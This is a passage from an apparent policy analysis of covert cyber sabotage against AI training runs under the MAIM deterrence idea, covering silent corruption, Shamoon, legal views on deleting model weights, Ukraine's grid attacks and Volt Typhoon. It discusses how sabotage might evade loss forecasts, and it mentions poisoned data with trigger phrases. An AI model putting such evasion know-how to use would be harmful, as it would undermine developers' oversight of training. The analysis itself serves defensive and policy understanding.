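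*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run, on 16,384 GPUs, to silent data corruption. It also reports that the cluster's speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Google's engineers therefore designed the software to repeat a step exactly, so that they could identify a faulty machine when the same step gave two different answers.

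### Whether natural faults would hide sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a disappointing training run to arouse little suspicion, and the operators' experience partly supports them. If a cluster already stops eight times a day, a ninth stop would be easy to overlook, and operators could blame a 1 per cent slowdown on warm weather. ByteDance's practice of removing suspect machines without a full diagnosis would often discard the evidence of an attack, but it would also undo the attack. Operators can replace a sabotaged computer without knowing that it was sabotaged, so disguising an attack as a natural fault does more to hide the saboteur's identity than to make the damage last.

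Whether sabotage survives this routine depends on where it is. If an attacker corrupts a few machines, their answers will differ from those of healthy machines, and checks designed for defective chips will find them. If the attacker changes the software on every machine, repeating the computation exactly gives the same wrong answer each time, and the check finds nothing. fast16 worked this way, so its makers only had to make sure that no clean computer was within easy reach, rather than defeat a sophisticated monitoring system.

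An AI company can also check its results against a forecast, which Iran's engineers lacked. Developers train small models first and use them to predict how a large one will perform. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its average error, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If a large run does much worse than forecast, the company has reason to investigate.

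A saboteur would risk detection whether or not the program degraded small training runs. Fast16 activated only in full-scale simulations, and an equivalent program that spared small runs would leave the large run's result below the forecast made from them. If it degraded the small runs too, the forecast and the result would fall together, but every model the company trained would be worse than its predecessors. A company that keeps its old models and software can run them again for comparison. The attacker would have to keep the damage small enough to pass for bad luck, and damage that small might have little effect on a race.

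The loss forecast gives less protection against damage to a single skill. Loss measures how well a model predicts text on average, and developers are much worse at forecasting particular skills than the loss. A saboteur who could impair only the model's ability to do AI research might leave the loss almost unchanged. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a large model, and it would require a far better understanding of how training produces particular skills than developers now have. Poisoned data also escapes these checks, because the machines process it correctly. To find it, a developer has to examine the data or stumble on the phrase that triggers the bad behaviour.

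"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, is therefore right that a saboteur could probably remain unidentified for some time. Its argument is weaker if it assumes that the damage would also go unnoticed, at least when the damage is large. Detection depends largely on whether the company keeps one installation, with its own copy of the software, that nobody can reach from the main cluster. The victims of fast16 apparently tried other versions of their program, but as far as anyone knows, they didn't try a clean computer.

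### The price of late detection

The cost of an attack depends largely on how long the owner takes to notice it. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $200,000 an hour. The table shows what the owner loses if an attack wastes all the work done until the owner discovers it.

| Event | Hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open stop, with work resumed after half an hour | 0.5 | $100,000 |
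| Silent corruption found after one day | 24 | $4.8 million |
| Silent corruption found after twenty days | 480 | $96 million |
| Silent corruption found at the end of a 100-day run | 2,400 | $480 million |

An attacker would have to stop the cluster 960 times to do as much damage as twenty days of silent corruption. These figures are upper limits, since partly spoiled work may still be usable. They also assume the owner has kept a checkpoint from before the corruption began. An owner who deletes old checkpoints to save storage may have to restart from the beginning, even if the attack was recent.

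Early detection is cheap by comparison. Repeating 1 per cent of the work on a separate system would cost the owner $48,000 a day, or $4.8 million over a 100-day run. Finding the corruption after one day instead of twenty would save $91.2 million, so the checks would pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack during the run were above about 5 per cent. Companies that already look for defective chips have much of what they need. The extra expense is in keeping the second system separate and getting its software from a trusted source rather than from the cluster it checks.

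Lost time is harder to replace than lost money in a race, but twenty days is a small part of the six-month lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney attribute to the United States. To erase that lead, a saboteur would have to cause nine such delays or spoil nearly two 100-day runs from start to finish. After the first, the company would know it could not trust its results and would have good reason to look for an intruder as well as a faulty chip.

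## Shamoon: whether destroying data or model weights counts as damage

A saboteur who cannot falsify an AI company's calculations might delete its files instead. The company would notice at once, but if no copy of a model's weights survived, it would have to train the model again. The best-known early precedent is Shamoon, malware that wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, in August 2012. Lawyers still disagree about whether wiping data in this way counts as damage.

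### What happened at Saudi Aramco

On 15 August 2012, when most of Aramco's staff were on holiday for Ramadan, a program now called Shamoon began erasing the company's office computers. It overwrote documents, spreadsheets and e-mails with meaningless data and an image of a burning American flag, so nobody could recover them. It could also destroy the record a Windows computer needs to start. CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)* puts the loss at three-quarters of Aramco's office PCs, or more than 30,000 machines. Technicians pulled cables out of servers around the world to stop the program spreading.

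Oil production continued at 9.5 million barrels a day because the drilling and pumping systems ran on isolated networks. Accounts differ on how the attack affected the rest of the business. Aramco announced within two weeks that it had restored its main internal networks and that the workstations had been "cleaned and restored to service" (The Register, *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits*, 2012). It also claimed that the attack had not affected sales, distribution or finance, according to Tech Monitor (2012).

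Chris Kubecka, a consultant whom Aramco hired after the attack, described much worse disruption in CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015). She recalled employees writing reports on typewriters and faxing contracts one page at a time. Aramco turned away domestic tanker trucks because it had no way to take payment, and after 17 days it began giving oil away to keep the country supplied. It bought 50,000 hard drives directly from factories in Southeast Asia and needed five months to bring its systems back online.

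Aramco did not respond when CNNMoney asked it to confirm this. The two timetables are compatible, since a company can restart its main servers in ten days and still need months to rebuild the rest securely. But if Aramco was turning trucks away, its sales and distribution were affected. Kubecka also said that the purchase raised hard drive prices worldwide, but 50,000 drives seem too few to do that in an industry that sold hundreds of millions a year.

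A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility and cited the Saudi monarchy's conduct in Syria, Bahrain and other countries. American intelligence officials blamed Iran but published no specific evidence. Accounts of how the attackers got in also differ. Kubecka described a technician who clicked on a link in a scam e-mail, while CCDCOE attributes the breach to an insider with privileged access. Less than two weeks after the Saudi Aramco attack, another attack knocked the Qatari gas company RasGas offline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas*. A new version of Shamoon hit several Saudi organisations in 2016.

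In a speech that October, the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, called Shamoon "probably the most destructive attack that the private sector has seen to date" and a significant escalation (transcribed in Lawfare's *SecDef Panetta Speech on Cybersecurity*). He did not call it a use of force or name Iran as the attacker. The only cyberattacks he said might lead the United States to act first were those that would cause significant physical destruction in the country or kill Americans. As of 2021, CCDCOE knew of no state that had called a non-destructive operation against its own critical infrastructure a use of force, so Saudi Arabia had apparently not done so either.

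In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a group called Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, an Iranian state-owned bank that it accused of financing the armed forces. Many observers link the group to Israel. If Israel was responsible, the operation fell under the law of armed conflict, which has its own rules about what a belligerent may damage.

### The functionality test

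In peacetime, lawyers would ask whether wiping a company's computers is a use of force under the UN Charter. In war, they would ask whether it is an "attack", which a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". A single shot can be an attack in this sense. The Charter's "armed attack", which permits self-defence, is a different concept. Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual adapts the treaty's definition to cyber operations, covering any that are reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

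The main protections for civilians depend on this definition. A commander may not attack civilian objects, must take precautions to spare them, and may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If erasing a civilian bank's records is not an attack, most of these restrictions do not apply.

Lost data can make an operation an attack in two ways. The computers that held it may count as damaged because they no longer work, or the data may itself be an object that somebody has destroyed. The manual's experts disagreed about both. On the first, as Schmitt, in *The Law of Cyber Warfare*, recounts, they held four positions:

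- Some counted only physical harm to people and tangible things.
- The majority also counted interference with functionality, at least when the owner had to repair the equipment. Their example was a power grid that works again only after its owner replaces the control system or parts of it.
- Several members of this majority thought that having to reinstall the operating system was enough.
- Others in the majority went further and counted any case in which equipment will not work until its owner restores lost data.

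None of them counted an operation that merely blocked a service without altering or destroying data.

If Shamoon had struck during a war, whether it counted as an attack would have depended on what Aramco had to do to get its computers working again. Wiping a hard drive does not physically damage it, so experts who required physical harm would have said there was no attack. Aramco did have to reinstall software and restore files, which would have been enough for experts who held either of the two broadest views. Experts who required that parts be replaced would have needed to know whether the drives were still usable, and the accounts conflict. Panetta said the computers "had to be replaced", Aramco said it had cleaned them, and Brookings' *Pentagon chief reveals classified cyber threats that you read in August* says they were "disinfected". Aramco may have bought new drives only to save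 time. It would be odd if the lawfulness of wiping a civilian company's computers depended on that decision, which is a good reason to count reinstallation as repair.

### Whether data is an object

Most of the experts also concluded, in the commentary to what is now Rule 100, that data is not an object. A 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, had described an object as something "visible and tangible", and data is neither. On this view, deleting data matters only if it causes injury, physical damage or a loss of functionality. A minority would have counted as objects at least the data that equipment needs to run. Schmitt replies that the equipment is the object in such a case and its failure is the damage.

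CCDCOE's *Military objectives* shows that states are divided too. Israel, Denmark and Chile side with the majority. Finland, Germany, Norway, Romania and Costa Rica extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data, although Romania calls its view preliminary. Costa Rica argues that tax records and electoral lists had this protection when they were on paper. France treats "content data" such as bank and medical records as protected. Brazil and Switzerland leave the question open.

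The ICRC now goes further than its 1987 wording and argues that allowing people to delete essential civilian data would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. This argument would protect hospital records but not necessarily every file on a company's servers.

Most governments have not said whether destroying data counts as damage. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and 32 of those covered the law of armed conflict (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*). CCDCOE does not list the United States or China among the states that have taken a view on data.

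Schmitt, who directed the manual, did not expect the majority's view to last, because governments now depend more on digital records than on paper ones. But he doubted that states would ever treat all data as objects, since every lost civilian file would then count as civilian damage. He expected states to protect only the data behind essential civilian services.

Even if data counts as an object, it can be a lawful target if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Germany states that this can apply to "data stocks". France includes systems and data that an enemy will foreseeably use for military purposes, so an unfinished model intended for the armed forces could be a target before anyone has used it. The experts also considered any object with both civilian and military uses a military objective, however small the military share. In a war,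 an enemy could therefore lawfully erase a commercial model that an army also uses, provided the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

### What carries over to peacetime

Deleting data is a use of force if the scale and effects of the operation are comparable to those of conventional force. Wiping a dam's control data and flooding a valley would meet that test even if data is not legally an object. A government can also protect data in war without treating its deletion in peacetime as force. Germany does not require physical damage for an operation to count as an attack in war, but for a use of force it requires effects comparable to those of a traditional military operation.

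The two definitions are worth keeping separate because broadening them has opposite effects. A broad definition of "attack" restrains fighting in war by putting more civilian property off limits, while a broad definition of "armed attack" in peacetime lets the victim respond with missiles to more kinds of operation. A government that wanted to limit violence could consistently prefer a broad definition of "attack" and a narrow definition of "armed attack".

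The wartime definition can matter before a war begins. Schmitt suggests that any cyber operation by one state against another that qualifies as an "attack" could be enough to start an international armed conflict. A state that counts data as an object might then conclude, after losing an important database, that the law of armed conflict already applied. That alone would not give it a right of self-defence, which requires an armed attack.

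The reasoning behind the functionality test also applies here, because what the owner must do to recover indicates how severe the operation was. Schmitt thought that states might come to equate destroying data with physical destruction when it severely disrupts a country's society, economy or government. Norway has moved in this direction. Its examples of possible uses of force, quoted by the Lieber Institute, include the use of "crypto viruses", which make data unreadable, against power grids or banks. In 2011, two Dutch advisory bodies set a higher threshold for an armed attack. They excluded the disruption of banking transactions but thought that an operation against the entire financial system might qualify.

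Most deletions would fall well below these thresholds. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* describes a fictional case much like Shamoon, in which malware makes companies' computers inoperable and most victims recover their data from backups. It covers sovereignty, intervention and countermeasures, but not the use of force. Remotely erasing another state's data may not even violate its sovereignty, since the manual's experts could not agree on this in the first edition.

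### Model weights deleted, corrupted or copied

No government appears to have said how it would classify an operation against model weights. The table applies the different views of what counts as an "attack" in war to four things a saboteur or spy might do to the weights, assuming the chips and the operating system are unharmed.

| What happens to the weights | Only physical harm counts | Repair or reinstallation counts | Restoring data counts | Data is an object |
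|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, but a backup survives | No attack | No attack | Attack, if machines cannot work until the owner reloads the weights | Attack, unless the loss is trivial |
| Deleted, with no backup | No attack | No attack | Disputed | Attack |
| Subtly corrupted | Attack only if physical harm is foreseeable | Attack only if physical harm is foreseeable | Possibly an attack | Attack |
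| Copied and left intact | No attack | No attack | No attack | No attack |

If a backup survives, the owner loses the work done since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. At the assumed $2 per chip per hour, a lost day on a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million. Causing this loss in peacetime would not be a use of force under any published view, unless something essential depended on the weights.

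If no backup survives, the company loses the model. Repeating a 100-day training run on the same cluster would cost $480 million and take another 100 days, and in a race the delay matters more than the money. The company would still have its researchers' knowledge and probably its training data and software, so it would not have to repeat the research that led up to the run.

Destroying every copy of a model's weights would be difficult. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The checkpoint needed to resume training is several times larger but still easy to store elsewhere. Shamoon erased computers it could reach over Aramco's network but not the isolated production systems, and a drive in a safe would be similarly protected. To destroy it, a saboteur would need an insider, or would have to corrupt the backups for long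 enough that no clean copy remained.

The functionality test is hard to apply when a model's weights are permanently deleted. Every chip in the cluster still works, and the owner could start training another model the same day. The servers meant to run the lost model could run a different one. Some experts count a loss of function as damage if fixing it requires restoring data, and they would have to decide whether a machine's function is to compute or to run one particular model. The answer is simpler if data is an object, because the deletion destroyed it. The ICRC's argument would not necessarily help the owner, since an unreleased commercial model is hardly essential to civilians. Costa Rica's position would help, because its list of protected data includes corporate data.

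In peacetime, most governments would probably not call even a permanent deletion a use of force. The Netherlands might if the financial or economic impact were very serious, but $480 million is a loss for one company rather than a national economy. The victim state could still take countermeasures if the deletion amounted to an unlawful intervention, for instance because the attacker was trying to make it give up its AI programme.

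Corrupting weights can be more serious in law than deleting them. Israel and Denmark do not regard data as an object, but they accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it is expected to cause physical damage or injury. A corrupted model might steer a vehicle into a crowd, which a deleted model cannot do. The same foreseeable harm could make the operation a use of force in peacetime. If the corruption only makes the model less capable, the owner loses the work done since the corruption began, at a cost of up to $480 million, the cost of a full training run.

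When a spy copies model weights, the originals stay intact and the owner has nothing to rebuild. Germany states explicitly that breaking into a network and copying data is not an attack, and espionage in peacetime is not a use of force. But a rival with the leader's weights catches up without training a model, which could hurt the leader more than a 100-day delay. Copying weights may therefore change the race more than any other operation, even though it has the mildest legal classification.

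### The argument from a billion-dollar file

An owner whose weights had been erased might argue that a file costing a billion dollars to produce is property, and that destroying it is therefore as serious as burning down a data centre of the same value. That cost is plausible, since at the same assumed price a billion dollars would pay for 208 days of training on 100,000 chips. The argument has some support in the law. The scale-and-effects test compares consequences, whatever the means, and the manual's experts wrote of damage to "property", a word that in many countries' domestic law covers copyrights and other intangible things.

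But the ban on force does not depend on how much the affected property is worth. The Dutch advisers observed in 2011 that freezing a state's assets can hurt it badly but has never counted as prohibited force. If a government can withhold a billion dollars of what is clearly property without using force, a file's value cannot determine whether destroying it counts as force.

Production cost is also a poor measure of the harm. Deleting a file that cost a billion dollars to produce sets the owner back a few hours if there is a backup and most of a year if there isn't. The severity of the operation therefore depends on what the owner cannot recover, with the awkward result that the offence is graver when the company was less careful with its backups. An attacker who deliberately hunted down every copy would have little ground to object to that, but one who deleted a single copy and expected the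 owner to restore it might.

The owner would have a stronger case if the country relied on the model for essential services and could not replace it quickly. This would fit Schmitt's suggestion that states might one day equate such a loss of data with physical destruction. But a model used that widely would run on servers in many places, which makes it very hard to erase. An unfinished model would be easiest to destroy because it exists in few copies, but it also has the weakest claim to protection because nobody depends on it yet.

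A saboteur could not safely rely on this. In a 2020 statement quoted by CCDCOE, the American defence department acknowledged that a state targeted by a cyber operation may disagree with the attacker's view that the operation was not a use of force. Few governments have taken a position on whether deleting data counts as damage, and a government that had permanently lost its leading AI project would have a strong motive to call the deletion a use of force.

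## Ukraine's power cuts: stopping data centres through the grid

An attacker who cannot get into an AI company's network could try to cut off its electricity instead. Hendrycks and colleagues include cyberattacks on the power plants behind a data centre in their escalation ladder. Russian hackers have already blacked out parts of Ukraine at least three times. There have since been less clear-cut cases, with attacks in Poland and a blackout in Venezuela.

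### Three attacks on Ukraine's grid

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and disconnected about thirty substations. About 230,000 people lost power. The hackers also flooded the companies' call centres and, ninety minutes later, tried to wipe the computers that staff might have used to restore service. Employees switched to manual control, and everyone had power again within six hours. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer puts the lost electricity at about 0.015 per cent of Ukraine's daily consumption.

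The attack took 19 months to prepare. Sandworm, a hacking group that most analysts consider part of Russian military intelligence, sent the first deceptive e-mails in May 2014. It needed five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. All three companies noticed the intruders months before the blackout, but none acted, so Maschmeyer attributes the attack's success more to luck than to stealth.

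Sandworm struck again just before midnight on 17 December 2016, using malware to shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv. The grid lost 202.9 megawatts, enough for about 600,000 Ukrainian households by Maschmeyer's estimate. The operator had learned from the first attack and restored full power by hand in 75 minutes. This malware could also have caused lasting harm by disabling protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. That part of the attack failed because the hackers had misunderstood how the equipment read network addresses.

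The third blackout came during the full-scale war. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, report that the group caused an outage at a Ukrainian site, probably by tripping a substation's circuit breakers. They work for Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that responded to the incident. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques*, the intrusion began in June 2022 or earlier, the power failed on 10 October, and two days later the hackers erased data to hinder the investigation. The outage came as Russia began a series of missile strikes on infrastructure across the country. SiliconANGLE's *Mandiant* notes that the firm did not name the utility or give the extent of the outage, so outsiders cannot tell how much the hackers added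 to the damage from the missiles.

### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer uses the first two attacks to explain why cyber operations have achieved less than many theorists expected. He regards hacking as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly gets into an opponent's system and turns it against its owner. Getting in and staying hidden takes effort, which limits the attacker's speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity combines how severely each target is affected with how many targets there are, and control is how well the attacker can direct the system and the consequences of using it. Gaining in one of these tends to mean losing in the other two, which Maschmeyer calls the "subversive trilemma".

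He tests the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. The quickest, an attempt to disrupt the 2014 presidential election, took about three months, but the election commission restored its computers from backups before voting day. The two grid attacks took much longer and aimed at more serious effects, which the hackers could not sustain. NotPetya, destructive malware that took six months, did measurable economic damage but spread beyond its makers' control. BadRabbit, a more carefully built successor, took twelve months and hit only about 200 targets.

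The pattern is less regular than it looks. Maschmeyer says the Kyiv attack took 31 months to prepare, but he counts from the same e-mails of May 2014, so the hackers needed only twelve months after their first blackout. He ranks it the most severe of the five because of what the malware could have done, though he acknowledges that it achieved less than the 2015 attack. The 2022 attack may have taken only a few months to prepare, but its extent is unknown, so it is unclear whether Sandworm gave up intensity for speed.

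In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, Healey (2022) objected that the theory underrates cyber operations by ignoring several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) maintained in his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that such operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If he is right, this is a problem for MAIM, because a government that found a rival on the verge of superintelligence would need an attack that worked immediately, did serious damage and did not start a war, which requires speed, intensity and control at once.

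Artificial intelligence might loosen these limits. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the human labour that hacking has required, and proposes comparing the speed of an attack with the speed of recovery. If AI systems could attack faster than a victim could repair, even reversible effects would become permanent in practice. Two of the five authors work for Dreadnode, where one of them builds offensive cyber agents, so they have some commercial interest in this conclusion. Ukraine's recoveries also suggest that attacking faster would have achieved little once employees were operating the switches by hand. A more automated grid, with fewer people able to run it manually, would be more exposed.

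### Poland and Caracas

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson. The attacks did not reduce energy generation or distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026).

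CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The hackers shut down its steam turbine and water treatment, which interrupted electricity production. The operators responded quickly and nobody lost heating. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. Analysts suspect Russian hackers but disagree about which of two rival agencies they are linked to. CERT Polska points to a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, whereas the security firms ESET and Dragos suspect Sandworm, according to Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*.

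The Venezuelan case is harder to interpret. Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 as American forces moved in to capture President Nicolás Maduro. Donald Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise", and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects". Former officials told Axios that the outage looked like a military cyber operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026).

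Later official statements confirm that cyber operations contributed to the mission to capture Maduro, but not that they caused a blackout. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026), the head of Cyber Command, praises his personnel for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" into the mission, a phrase that could mean many things. In *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*, Matishak (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director said in September that cyber operations had supplied the intelligence used to locate Maduro.

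The physical damage is much better documented. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* collected videos and photographs of at least three substations with bullet holes, burnt equipment and leaking oil. Specialists who reviewed the material thought this damage could explain the outages by itself. A Venezuelan engineer whose team worked in the country said the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours, which the specialists considered typical of a physical attack. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that hackers caused the outage. The public evidence does not justify Bahrami and colleagues' level of confidence that Caracas was a well-timed cyber operation.

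One expert suggested to CyberScoop that hackers may have cut the power first and that troops then damaged the equipment so that nobody could restore power quickly. If so, the planners used weapons to keep the power off, which hackers had failed to do in Ukraine. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues more generally that once a military operation is under way, bombing infrastructure gives a certainty that is hard to match with cyber operations.

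### Whether a power cut would stop a training run

The largest training clusters use more electricity than the Kyiv attack cut off. The Maryland and Sandia researchers estimate that Project Rainier, Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana, uses about 751 megawatts and that the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, uses about 295 megawatts, according to Help Net Security.

A site of this size usually takes its power from high-voltage transmission lines through its own substation, where transformers reduce the voltage. The Ukrainian companies hacked in 2015 delivered power locally, so a similar attack elsewhere might not affect such a site. The attack on the transmission substation near Kyiv is a closer precedent.

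If the grid fails, batteries take over almost instantly and last for minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. The generators can run for as long as fuel keeps arriving. A bank would normally protect its whole data centre this way, but an AI company might not. Project Rainier would need about 250 three-megawatt generators for full backup. A company that can resume training from a checkpoint may reasonably protect only the storage, the network and the cooling pumps.

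Some developers build gas-fired plants beside their data centres, often because the utility cannot connect the data centres to the grid soon enough. xAI installed gas turbines for its Colossus data centres near Memphis. A site that can run entirely on its own plant may keep running through a regional blackout. But someone could attack the plant's control systems, and the plant depends on a gas supply.

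Suppose all of this fails and the cluster goes dark for six hours. A ninety-day training run lasts 2,160 hours, so the cut takes up 0.3 per cent of it. The owner also loses the work done since the last checkpoint in permanent storage, because copies in the machines' memory are lost when the power goes off. Even five minutes of battery power should be enough to save a new checkpoint, but suppose the software did not do so and the last one was three hours old. If it then takes twelve hours to restart the cooling, test the machines and reconnect them, the total loss is 21 hours, or about 1 per cent of the run. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, this would cost a site with Project Rainier's estimated 471,000 processors about $20 million.

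Bahrami and colleagues complain that military planners lack a common measure for cyber and physical attacks, so they class a six-hour outage as "disruption" and a wrecked substation as "damage". For a training run, hours of lost work can serve as that measure.

| What happens to the site's power | Hours lost | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Cut for 75 minutes, as near Kyiv in 2016 | 1.25 | 0.06% |
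| Cut for six hours, as in 2015 | 6 | 0.3% |
| Cut for six hours, with three hours of work lost and twelve hours to restart | 21 | 1% |
| One third unavailable for the whole run | 1,080 | 50% |
| All unavailable for a year | 8,760 | 406% |

Even if each six-hour cut delayed the run by 21 hours, an attacker would need about 34 cuts, or one every three and a half days, to delay it by a month. Ukraine's grid operator restored power much faster after the second attack, and an American utility would presumably look for the intruder long before there had been 34 cuts.

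The long preparation is less of a problem than it would be for an attack on the training software, which developers rewrite constantly. Substations may keep the same equipment for decades, so access gained before a training run could still be useful when the run starts. Rudd accuses Chinese hackers of gaining access to American infrastructure for this kind of use in a crisis. Even with that access, they might cause only a short blackout.

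### Damage that takes months to repair

Unlike the others, the last two rows of the table assume that equipment has broken. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a utility without a spare commonly waits more than a year for a new one. If a site lost a third of its transformers before the run began, it could still train on two thirds of its chips. Assuming that speed falls in proportion, the run would take 135 days instead of 90. If the site lost all of its transformers, it would be idle for as long as four complete runs would take, unless the owner moved the work elsewhere or brought in other power.

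Cooling equipment is another possible target, because a data centre may be unusable without its pumps and chillers even if it has working chips and full power. These are smaller and more standardised than transformers, and owners can more easily keep spares. Gas turbines are harder to replace because, like transformers, they have long waiting lists. A developer who builds a private power plant to avoid relying on the grid may therefore depend on one turbine manufacturer instead.

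The delay is therefore roughly the time needed to replace the part with the longest wait, whatever that part costs. A company could lose more time to a broken transformer than to a fire that destroyed a few hundred expensive chips. It could protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping a spare transformer on site.

No hacker is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer on a working grid. The Kyiv malware shows that Sandworm was interested in lasting damage, but a small misunderstanding was enough to make it fail. Deliberately destroying another country's transformers would be a use of force, just as burning out the chips would be.

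### Who else loses power

Maschmeyer uses a conversion of one megawatt to about 750 American households, which means Project Rainier draws as much power as about 563,000 households. Equipment that can supply such a site could supply a city. Whether the same equipment also serves a city depends on how the utility has connected the site.

If a data centre has its own substation, a sufficiently skilled attacker with detailed knowledge of that installation could disconnect it without cutting power to anyone else, although the grid operator would have to cope with the sudden loss of so much demand. An attacker with less time or control might have to black out the surrounding region. The data centre might then be the customer best able to keep running, since it has batteries and perhaps its own power plant, which most of its neighbours lack.

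A short blackout may do them little harm. The one near Kyiv happened at night, when most people were asleep, and barely made the Ukrainian news. But a long one can be deadly. Venezuela's blackout of 2019, which most experts blamed on a fire and years of neglect, affected at least 18 states, and RUSI cites reports of 26 deaths, including six children, as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. In winter, people can also die of cold. Long or frequent blackouts are the most likely to delay an AI project, but they are also the most dangerous to everyone else on the grid.

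This weakens the claim that cyber sabotage is the restrained alternative to an airstrike. A missile aimed at a data centre may kill the people inside, but a hospital in the next town keeps its electricity. A regional blackout harms people who have nothing to do with AI, and the attacker cannot be sure when it will end. RUSI adds that a poorly maintained grid is easier to disrupt but may fail unpredictably.

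The law may also treat the blackout more severely. Norway considers that sabotaging a power grid could be a use of force. Cutting a cluster's electricity through the public grid could therefore turn a minor violation into a grave one, and the United States might respond with missiles.

Building data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would not help if a remote site shared its transmission lines with a city. If the site had its own power plant and no connection to the public grid, an attacker could cut its power without hurting the neighbours, but would first have to break into that plant.

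## Volt Typhoon: access planted in peacetime as leverage

Sandworm, the Russian group behind Ukraine's power cuts, spent many months preparing the first one. A government that found a rival close to superintelligence might not have that long, so it would need to have broken in already. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in peacetime, to be able to disrupt it later. American agencies say a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon has done this for years in American power, water and transport networks. If holding such access is enough to influence a rival, MAIM might work without anyone carrying out the sabotage.

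### What the American agencies found

Microsoft disclosed the campaign on 24 May 2023, alongside a warning from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The company had found the hackers in communications, transport, utility and other organisations in Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the group wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, according to VOA's *Microsoft Says China-Backed Hacker Targeted Critical Infrastructure in Guam, US* (2023).

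By February 2024 the American government was more certain. After investigating break-ins at energy, water, transport and communications organisations, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers, who had kept access to some networks for at least five years, were preparing to disrupt physical services.

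They had several reasons for thinking this was not ordinary spying. Some victims were small organisations that mattered mainly because they served larger ones or important places. Once the hackers had administrators' passwords, they explored the network and then did very little, whereas a spy would normally start copying documents. The hackers came back mostly for fresh passwords, and in one organisation they probably took the password database from three servers over four years. They also looked for ways to get from office computers to operational technology, the control systems that run pumps, circuit breakers and other machinery. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have reached another.

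Dragos, a firm that protects industrial control systems, came to the same view after investigating a midsize American power company. The hackers had been in the company's systems for more than 300 days, according to Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity*. They never got beyond the office network, but they stole maps and information about the control systems. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, concluded that they were working out how to cut the power in future.

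This is better evidence of what the hackers could do than of what China had decided to do. The advisory describes access and reconnaissance, but no disruption. Rob Joyce of the NSA described the aim as "societal panic", which would make the United States turn inward during a conflict (The Record's *US is still chasing down pieces of Chinese hacking operation*). His interpretation of the choice of targets is plausible but unconfirmed.

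### The meeting in Geneva

China has consistently denied responsibility in public. In 2023 its foreign ministry called the allegations "a collective disinformation campaign" by the five allied countries, according to Al Jazeera's *Microsoft says China-sponsored hackers targeted infrastructure*. Chinese officials also blamed a criminal group.

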